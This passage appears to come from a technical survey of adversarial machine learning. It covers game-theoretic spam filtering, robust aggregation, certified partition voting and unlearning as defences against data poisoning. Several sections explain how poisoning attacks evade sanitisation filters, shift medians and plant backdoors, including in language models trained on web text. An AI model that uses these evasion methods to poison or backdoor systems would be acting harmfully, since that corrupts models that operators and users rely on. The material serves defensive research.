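In a related game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) identifies conditions under which this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. This is useful because, with several equilibria, each side might prepare for a different one. The paper also derives two classifiers from the game and tests them on spam. But the defender needs to know both sides' objective functions to calculate the equilibrium.

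### Simulating an attacker with unknown aims

Rios Insua and colleagues object that real attackers hide this information. They propose adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims, costs and beliefs, then simulates what the attacker would do. The method supports only the defender's decision and doesn't solve for an equilibrium.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, applied this to spam in a method called ACRA:

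1. Train an ordinary classifier on clean mail to learn how common each kind of message is among spam and legitimate mail.
2. When a message arrives, list the original messages that a spammer could have turned into it.
3. For each original, draw a possible spammer at random, with particular gains, costs and beliefs about what the filter will catch.
4. Work out that spammer's best choice, and repeat with many others. The share who would produce the message that arrived is the estimated probability of that change.
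5. Multiply each probability by how common the original is among spam, add up the results and compare the total with how common the message is in legitimate mail. Then choose the answer with the highest expected value, allowing for the cost of each kind of mistake.

Take a spam message that contains only "prize". In a simplified version of steps 3 and 4, four of the simulated spammers might look like this:

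| Value of getting through | Cost of adding "meeting" | His estimate that the plain version gets through | His estimate that the altered version gets through | Net gain from adding it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 10% | 70% | 2.5 | Add it |
| 1 | 0.8 | 20% | 60% | −0.4 | Leave it |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | −0.9 | Leave it |
| 3 | 0.4 | 10% | 50% | 0.8 | Add it |

The third spammer suspects that the filter accounts for the trick. If 700 of 1,000 simulated spammers add the word, messages with both words make up 2 + 0.7 × 60 = 44% of spam. These messages are 92% likely to be spam, so the filter blocks them. Messages with only "prize" make up 18% of spam and are 90% likely to be spam, so the filter blocks those too. A defender who was certain that spammers would add the word would have let messages with only "prize" through.

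The spammer's beliefs are the hardest part to estimate, because they can include layers of beliefs about the defender's beliefs, as in an I-POMDP. Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding layers only until the defender has no more information to model them. In their experiments, they centred the spammer's estimate on the filter's probability that the message was spam and added some uncertainty.

### Tests on spam and malware

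Naveiro and colleagues used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded which of 54 words each contained. The simulated spammer could add one word per message. The figures for unaltered mail come from Rios Insua and colleagues.

| Filter | Test mail | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Unaltered | 88.6% | 19% | About 7% |
| Naive Bayes | Attacked | 76.1% | 50% | About 7% |
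| ACRA | Attacked | 91.9% | 17.7% | 1.9% |

Both papers give the rate at which naive Bayes blocks legitimate mail as 0.680. That can't be right given the classifier's accuracy, but 0.068 is consistent with it.

ACRA did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. The simulated spammer almost always added a word, so a suspicious message that he would have altered further, like the one containing only "prize", was probably legitimate. Much of this advantage therefore depends on spammers behaving as predicted.

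The main test made the spammer easy to predict, because the defender's probability distributions were centred on the spammer's true gains and costs, and those for the gains were narrow (mean 5, standard deviation 0.1). In a further test, Naveiro and colleagues varied the spammer's beliefs about what the filter would catch. They compared ACRA with a filter designed as if those beliefs were known exactly. The two did about equally well when the assumed beliefs were nearly right, and ACRA did better when they were further off. Building in too much uncertainty made ACRA worse. Its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout, but the spammer was still only adding words.

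When the spammer could add two words, ACRA's accuracy on three email collections was 90.4%, 82.4% and 95.8%, compared with 72.4%, 53.4% and 80.0% for naive Bayes. On the last two collections, naive Bayes missed every spam message.

The method can require a lot of computation. If a spammer could change any of the 54 words, each message would have 2⁵⁴ possible originals, but if he could add only one word, it would have at most 55. Checking a random half of the possible originals lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%.

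ACRA handles only two classes and requires a classifier that models how common each kind of input is. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues removed both restrictions in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020). Their version draws possible original inputs from a model of clean data, simulates an attack on each, and keeps those whose attacked version closely resembles the input that arrived.

They tested it on software that was either harmless or one of three kinds of malware. Changing one of a malicious program's 76 features cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 68% to 52%, while the new method reached 66% under the same attack. A simpler defence, which treated all programs that differed by one feature as equally likely to be the original, stayed at 52%. The defender therefore had to predict which change the attacker would choose, as well as allow for a change. But the defender's estimates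 were again centred on the attacker's true values.

Drawing originals in this way takes too much computation for images, so Gallego and colleagues moved the simulation into training. They used a form of adversarial training that randomly varies the strength and length of the attack. On handwritten digits, a small network trained this way resisted two gradient attacks better than one trained with standard adversarial training.

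All these tests concern evasion and assume clean training data, but a filter that retrains on incoming mail may not have clean data. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a thesis that extends ACRA, has the same limits. Rios Insua and colleagues give a general formula that also averages over ways the attacker might have poisoned the training data, but their worked classification example covers only evasion.

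### The Naval Research Laboratory's repeated game

The US Naval Research Laboratory ran a project from 2017 to 2020 to combine learning with reasoning about deception. *Adversarial Online Learning* (Collins and Dasgupta, 2020) describes the project's goals as demonstrating weaknesses in models that learn online and developing countermeasures. The main countermeasure was a repeated game in which the learner chooses among classifiers that differ in how well they resist attacks.

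Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020), in *Playing to Learn Better*, tested this on Yelp reviews, which the learner had to label as positive or negative. They trained one network on ordinary reviews, then two further versions on reviews with one or two characters replaced. The last column shows the learner's accuracy when it chose among the three using one of two selection rules.

| Characters replaced | Ordinary network | Trained on one replacement | Trained on two replacements | Choosing among the three |
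|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| One | 86.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Two | 77.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| Three | 68.1% | 70.6% | 75.0% | 72.2% |

Each network has a cost of use. The learner doesn't know how strong the next attack will be, so it practises against a simulated attacker, a method called self-play. The learner searches through possible sequences of moves and updates its estimate of how often the attacker uses each attack strength.

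Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, the ordinary network costs 0.01 per review and the most resistant one costs 0.04. On unaltered reviews, the resistant network is only 0.08 percentage points more accurate, so the ordinary one is better value. With two characters replaced, the gap is 4.46 points, which justifies the extra cost. If every review is either unaltered or has two replacements, the learner should switch to the resistant network once the estimated share of altered reviews exceeds two-thirds.

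Collins and Dasgupta state that the method cut classification costs by 30–40% without reducing accuracy or precision, in tests on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and email. They give no table of results or costs to support this. In the Yelp test, the learner was 0.7 to 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the most resistant network used alone.

The saving also depends on how Dasgupta and colleagues counted costs. They include the expense of obtaining altered reviews and training on them, but a defender who keeps all three networks has already done both. The networks share the same design, so each should take about the same amount of computing to run.

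The Yelp test was also narrower than the project's title suggests. The networks didn't update during it, and the attacker altered only the reviews the learner had to label. Poisoning was one of the project's three topics, but the final report includes no results from poisoning a model while it was learning. After six rounds of practice, the learner's estimate came within about 5% of the attacker's true mix of strengths, but the researchers had set that mix and the simulated attacker wasn't trying to hide it. Dasgupta and colleagues didn't test an attacker who uses "low and slow" tactics to mislead the learner, leaving that for future work.

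A later version allowed for attackers who don't always make their best move. Collins and Dasgupta report that it improved costs by a further 5–10% in preliminary tests.

### When the model of the attacker is wrong

A wrong prediction can be worse than none. In the two-word example, the ordinary filter blocks messages that contain only "prize". If the defender thinks spammers add "meeting" more than 96.7% of the time, the improved filter lets those messages through, so a spammer can get past it without adding a word.

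The spammer can also cause the defender to make a wrong prediction. Suppose the defender starts with no records, counts every spam message with both words as altered, and uses the same standard estimate as the learner in the coin game. After 29 such messages in a row, the estimate is 30/31, or 96.8%. The filter blocks all 29, but the spammer can then send a million plain messages before the defender can correct the estimate.

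Rios Insua and colleagues gave a reinforcement learner a similar model, which predicted its opponent's next move from how often the opponent had made each move before. The game was Chicken, in which each player either gives way or presses on:

| | Opponent gives way | Opponent presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives way | Both get 0 | Agent gets −2, opponent gets 1 |
| Agent presses on | Agent gets 1, opponent gets −2 | Both get −4 |

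The agent learned to press on while its opponent gave way, which is the agent's best outcome. But the opponent was an ordinary Q-learner with no model of the agent. With these payoffs, the agent does better by giving way once it estimates that the opponent will press on more than a third of the time. An opponent who knew this could keep pressing on, losing 4 points a round until the agent's estimate passed one third. After that, the opponent would gain 1 point a round and the agent would lose 2, even though the agent now correctly predicted the opponent's next move.

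## Protecting a model that must keep learning

A model of the attacker can be wrong, so an operator also needs safeguards that don't depend on knowing who is attacking or why. These safeguards can act before a data item enters the system, as it enters, while the model updates, or after the update. Most also slow the model's response to real change.

### Before entry: who sent the data, and how much

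Provenance is a record of where an item came from and when it arrived. An operator can use it to limit how much any one source contributes. Suppose 50 sensors each send one reading an hour, and an attacker makes one of them send 450, which is 90% of the new total. If the learner accepts only one reading an hour from each sensor, the attacker's share falls to 2%. In the running average described earlier, the largest long-run shift an attacker can cause is proportional to this share, so the quota makes that shift 45 times smaller.

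The quota also restricts honest sources. If only one sensor is close enough to observe a new threat, the learner discards most of that sensor's reports.

An attacker can respond by creating more sources. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that one person can pose as many users. They rely instead on arrival dates, which an attacker usually can't set directly. The attacker can still choose when to send an item, or block a legitimate one and resubmit it later. Digital signatures make it harder to add fake sensors, but a hijacked sensor can still sign false readings.

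### At entry: filters and the attacks built to pass them

A filter removes unusual items before the model trains on them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five kinds:

- One removes points far from the centre of their class.
- Another measures that distance only along the line between the two class centres.
- A third trains a model on all the data and removes the points it fits badly.
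- A fourth finds the main patterns in the data and removes points that don't follow them.
- The last removes points that are far from their nearest neighbours.

All the existing attacks tested failed against these filters. Three new attacks, designed to evade the filters, added poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data. They raised the error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam collection and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

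An attacker can evade some filters by placing false points close together. The nearest-neighbour filter measured the distance to the fifth-nearest point, so six identical false points all score zero, however far they are from the genuine data. Filters based on class centres are harder to evade this way, because a few points hardly move a centre. Against these filters, the attacker instead searches for the most damaging points inside the boundary.

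Another attack first chooses a bad model that would fit the poisoned training data well but make many errors on new data. It then looks for false points that would lead the learner to that model. Removing badly fitted points doesn't help, since the bad model fits the false points. Stronger regularisation, which limits how much any one point can affect the model, can increase the damage because the model has less freedom to fit the few false points without also changing its answers elsewhere.

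Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and full knowledge of the training procedure. A real attacker would usually know less, but the results still show that poisoned data doesn't have to look unusual.

Filtering also delays adaptation, because the first signs of a real change look unusual too. A filter that discards the most extreme 5% of items may remove those signs.

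### During the update: combining many reports

A learner with several sources can limit the effect of false reports without deciding which ones are false. Researchers study this mostly in federated learning, where hospitals, phones or other clients train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a central server. They call a client Byzantine if it may send anything, including false updates coordinated with other clients.

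Suppose seven sensors each propose a change to an estimate. Five honest ones propose 3, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and two false ones propose 100. The honest average is 5.2. The server could combine the seven reports in several ways:

| Rule | Result | How many false reports it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 32.3 | None, if reports can be any size |
| Median | 6 | Just under half |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two from each end | 6 | As many as it drops from each end |
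| Clipping every report to 10 at most, then averaging | 6.6 | No fixed number, but the damage grows with the false share |
| Krum, which picks the report closest to its neighbours | 6 | At most (n − 3)/2 of n reports |

The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while Krum compares whole updates. According to *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), Krum needs an upper limit on the number of malicious clients to be set in advance. Bulyan uses Krum to choose candidate updates and then takes their trimmed mean.

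These limits apply to the clients that report in a given round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the share of false clients may be much higher in some rounds than overall. For example, four false sensors among 20 are well within the limits of Krum and the median. But if only eight sensors report, including all four false ones, Krum can tolerate only two false sensors and the median lacks the honest majority it needs. An enemy could cause this by jamming honest sensors, without hijacking any others.

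A trimmed mean also needs a trim setting above the expected share of false clients. In a test in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), it began to fail when the share of false clients neared its trim setting of 30%. Plain averaging stayed accurate until about 20% of clients were false, then got sharply worse, falling to 32% accuracy when 35% were false. A single extreme report can ruin an average, so the simulated attacks were probably much weaker than the worst possible.

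An informed attacker sends believable reports. If the two false sensors above propose 7 instead of 100, the median is still 6, while the honest sensors alone would have given 5. The attacker can keep shifting the median this way without ever sending an outlier. Backdoors can also get past both the median and the trimmed mean. In every configuration tested in *LiBRA* (2026), both failed to resist a backdoor triggered by a pattern of pixels.

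Much of the harm from robust aggregation rules falls on honest clients that differ from the rest. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) tested several rules on data from real hospitals, whereas earlier tests mostly used 20 to 100 artificial clients. The unweighted median, trimmed mean and clipping gave less weight to whichever hospital's update was furthest from the consensus. On heart-disease data this was the smallest hospital, but on two other data sets the rules penalised hospitals with more data. Weighting hospitals by the size of their data sets helps preserve accuracy, but robustness then depends on the attacker's share of the data, and one large hospital could outweigh all the others.

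The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, has a similar problem. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that if honest clients form several groups, the median may fall between them and fit none. For an agent in the field, a sensor that disagrees with all the others may be giving false readings, or it may be the first to detect a change. Clipping would still let its report affect the model, but if each update is limited to 10, a change of 50 would take five updates.

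A central server can also isolate suspect sensors or give their reports less weight. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) treats this as a game between the server and those sending false reports.

### Partition voting: a guarantee for each answer

A certified defence comes with a proof that poisoning below a stated amount can't change a particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their answers by vote. A fixed formula assigns each item to a part using only the item's content, so adding an item can't move any others.

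Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that an email is spam. One added or removed item affects one part, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote takes one from the winner and can give one to the other side. After 19 changes the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and the answer stands. The twentieth could produce a tie. In general, the number of changes an answer is certain to survive is

(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

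where t is 1 if a tie goes to the runner-up and 0 if it goes to the winner. For this email, the result is 19 or 20. Altering an existing item counts as removing one and adding another, so it may change two votes. Nineteen changes therefore cover only nine altered items.

The table shows how much poisoning the method could certify against for at least half of the test images. If the attacker can change only labels, a variant of the method lets every model use all the images without their labels, which improves the models and usually widens the margin.

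| Images | Added or removed items | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | Over 300 |

The CIFAR-10 result for added items is weak, since nine items are less than 0.02% of its 50,000 training images. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data.

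An attacker who knows about the vote can choose an input on which the models already disagree. If they vote 52 to 48, the answer is certain to survive only one change, or two if the winner also wins ties. The attacker can also use evasion, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Partition voting needs a lot of data. An agent with 300 observations could give each of 100 models only three. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes how to get larger guarantees by using each item to train several models. If a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

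The method doesn't directly suit language models, which choose one token at a time instead of picking from a short list of answers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) proposes a version that calculates how much poisoned data an attacker would need to make a model produce a specific harmful word or phrase. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantee.

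### Voting by month

Wang and Feizi adapted the vote to systems that collect data continuously. They train a new model on each month's data and let the latest 24 models vote. An attacker active for one month can affect only that month's model, however many false items the attacker sends.

Suppose the models vote 20 to 4. An attack lasting seven months can change at most seven votes, so the winning answer would still lead by at least 13 to 11. An eighth month could produce a tie. If an attack is suspected to have already happened before the vote, the same calculation shows that seven months or less of it can't have changed which answer won.

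The test used 191,939 news headlines, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. Ordinary accuracy stayed close to the 54% that a single model trained on the latest month achieved. For a sizable share of the headlines, the answer was guaranteed not to change under attacks as long as six to nine months. The models were simple classifiers that shared a pretrained language model, so voting added little computation.

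A patient attacker can outlast this defence, for example with the slow attacks described earlier. The vote can also delay real adaptation. If a word changes its meaning and every older model gets it wrong, the vote stays wrong until 13 of the 24 monthly models have learned the new meaning. Older data can greatly reduce accuracy in a fast-moving subject. A single model trained on the latest month classified 59% of world news headlines correctly, while one trained on the latest 12 months classified only 26% correctly. But for headlines about college, the longer period raised accuracy from 42% to 57%.

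### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

Partition voting protects the answer to one question after training. Bose and colleagues instead limit the average loss of a model that updates on every item while an attacker watches it and adapts. They assume that honest data come from one unchanging distribution, that each item has the same fixed chance of being false, and that false items must lie within known bounds.

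Their method assigns a score to every possible state of the model. The running average shows how it works. Suppose the honest level is 100, a fifth of the readings are false, and every reading must lie between 0 and 200. The estimate moves 5% of the way to each reading. If it is currently D above the honest level, one more reading changes that distance on average by

−0.05 × D + 0.05 × 0.2 × (false reading − 100)

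Let the score be 20 times the distance. Its average change is then −D + 0.2 × (false reading − 100), where D is the current error. Adding D leaves 0.2 × (false reading − 100), which is at most 20 whatever the attacker does. Because the readings are bounded, so are the estimate and the score, and the score's changes average out to zero over a long run. The average error therefore can't exceed 20, the same limit found earlier for the running average. Bose and colleagues proved the same kind of result for any learner and any score. It is difficult to find a score that gives a useful limit, but they found one for estimating means and one for linear classifiers.

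In their tests, linear classifiers learned to separate pairs of image classes, such as the digits 1 and 7, with 1–5% of the data poisoned. The researchers used other pairs of digits to choose the step size and the strength of regularisation, balancing ordinary performance against the guarantee. They tried two gradient attacks and label flipping. The loss under attack always stayed below the calculated limit, which is consistent with the proof but doesn't show how close the strongest attack would come to that limit.

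Bose and colleagues also tested a simple linear model that predicts how helpful people will find an assistant's answer. Its vulnerability depended heavily on the settings. They left deep learning, which real assistants use, to future work.

They reported that adding suitably shaped random noise to each update reduced the damage to estimates of means. This is surprising because the noise doesn't reduce the weight of a false item, and against the strongest possible attacker it should only increase the average squared error.

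Settings that limit the damage may also make the model slower to follow real change, and the theory doesn't cover drift. It also assumes that the attacker's share is fixed, which is false if the attacker can gain more accounts. An attacker who can send false items in a burst may do more damage at a chosen moment than the long-run average.

### After the update: testing, waiting and going back

An operator can test each new version on trusted data before releasing it. This catches general damage but often misses targeted attacks. If poisoning affects one case in 1,000, a random test set of 500 cases has only a 39% chance of including at least one affected case. A backdoor's trigger probably won't appear in the test set. Trusted test data can also go out of date, as in the spam filter's test of each message, and lead the operator to reject a version that has correctly adapted.

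Delaying the release gives the operator time to find poisoned data that looked harmless when it arrived. Wang and Feizi suggest that forcing attackers to sustain an attack for longer would give detectors more data. But a model released after a week's delay is always at least a week out of date. An attacker with no deadline can also wait, or plant a backdoor and leave it unused until the release.

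If poisoned data gets through, the operator can restore a saved version of the model. Suppose the operator saves a version each week and discovers in week 10 that poisoning began in week 4. Restoring the week 3 version removes the poison, but also seven weeks of learning from legitimate data. If the operator has kept the data and can separate out the false items, the model can relearn from the rest. An attacker may keep the poisoning hidden until the operator has deleted the last clean version, or may provoke repeated rollbacks so that the model never catches up with current conditions.

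### Trying to unlearn the poison

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a model while keeping everything else it has learned. Retraining without those examples does this exactly, but it takes a lot of computation for a large model, so researchers have developed approximate methods that adjust the existing model.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight approximate unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They made the task easier by giving each method the exact list of poisoned items, but no method could undo all the attacks, which included general damage to accuracy, targeted errors and backdoors. A method's success also depended on the task. The researchers concluded that these methods offered little benefit over retraining.

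They used one test to check for traces that accuracy wouldn't reveal. They added random noise to some training images and recorded it. The noise hardly affected the model's accuracy, but the trained model's gradients were correlated with it. After successful unlearning, the gradients should be no more correlated with the recorded noise than with fresh noise. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the operator had identified the poisoned data.

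The operator will probably find only some of the poison. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, found that most unlearning methods need the operator to identify most of the manipulated data. This includes full retraining, because the retrained model still learns from any poison the operator missed. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get rapidly worse once the identified share falls below 80%.

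In the experiments with poisoned web text, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, which suggests why a partial clean-up may achieve so little. If an attacker had planted 1,000 documents and the operator had found and removed 700, the retrained model would still learn from the other 300.

*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes an unlearning method designed to work from a partial list of the poisoned data. It removed poison better than the method it builds on, and reduced the average loss of accuracy caused by unlearning from 5.68% to 1.41%. *UTrace* (2024) traces poison to its contributor by measuring how the model changes when it unlearns each contributor's data. This becomes unreliable when unlearning clean and poisoned data has similar effects.

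Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned data that makes later deletion requests slow and computationally intensive. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), the attacker plants a trigger along with other data that counteracts it, so the backdoor stays weak during training. When the model unlearns the counteracting data, the backdoor grows stronger.

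### When nobody can check the updates

Several of these safeguards need either a person to judge whether a change is genuine or a link to other sensors. An agent that loses both can freeze its model, learn more slowly, or gate its learning by accepting only updates that meet certain conditions. The studies above didn't test this choice, but the running average gives a rough idea of how much it matters.

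Suppose the estimate is correct when contact ends, and the true level then rises by 0.5 an hour. The agent receives one reading an hour. Under attack, a fifth of the readings are false, each 100 below the true level. Normal learning moves the estimate 5% of the way to each reading, and slow learning moves it 1%. The average errors are:

| Hours without contact | Frozen | Slow, no attack | Slow, attacked | Normal, no attack | Normal, attacked |
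|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 11.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 16.4 | 23.0 | 8.3 | 25.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 31.4 | 44.1 | 9.4 | 29.3 |

If nobody attacks, normal learning is best throughout. Under attack, freezing the model is best for about the first 56 hours. After that, the frozen model is so out of date that even learning from poisoned data works better. Slow learning mainly delays the attack's effect, since the estimate would eventually shift by just as much. How long freezing remains best depends on how fast conditions change and how much of the data is false, and the agent may not know either.

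With gating, the agent doesn't have to treat all data the same way. It could keep learning from sources that an adversary would find hard to fake, and store the rest for later review. It could also stop learning when its results look abnormal, much as the game-playing agents switch to a defensive policy. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* treats rejecting a suspicious task as the extreme case of regularisation, in which the penalty for changing the model is so large that the model stays the same. But rejection doesn't help against the slow, steady poisoning for which the theory offers no guarantee.

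Limiting how far the model can move in total from its last reviewed version would contain a slow attack that passes every check on individual updates. The limit would also block some legitimate learning. If it is 15 and the true value changes by 50, the model ends up 35 short. The agent could instead let a copy learn freely while the reviewed model keeps making the decisions. The operator could compare the two once contact returns, but until then the agent's decisions would not benefit from the new data.

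The enemy may also decide when contact ends, by jamming the agent's radio. The enemy can then change tactics if the agent always stops learning when cut off, or stage evidence to mislead it if it always keeps learning. One compromise is to stop learning at first and resume after a set time, with a limit on how much the model can change in total. An enemy who knew the set time could wait for it, but would have to keep jamming until then.
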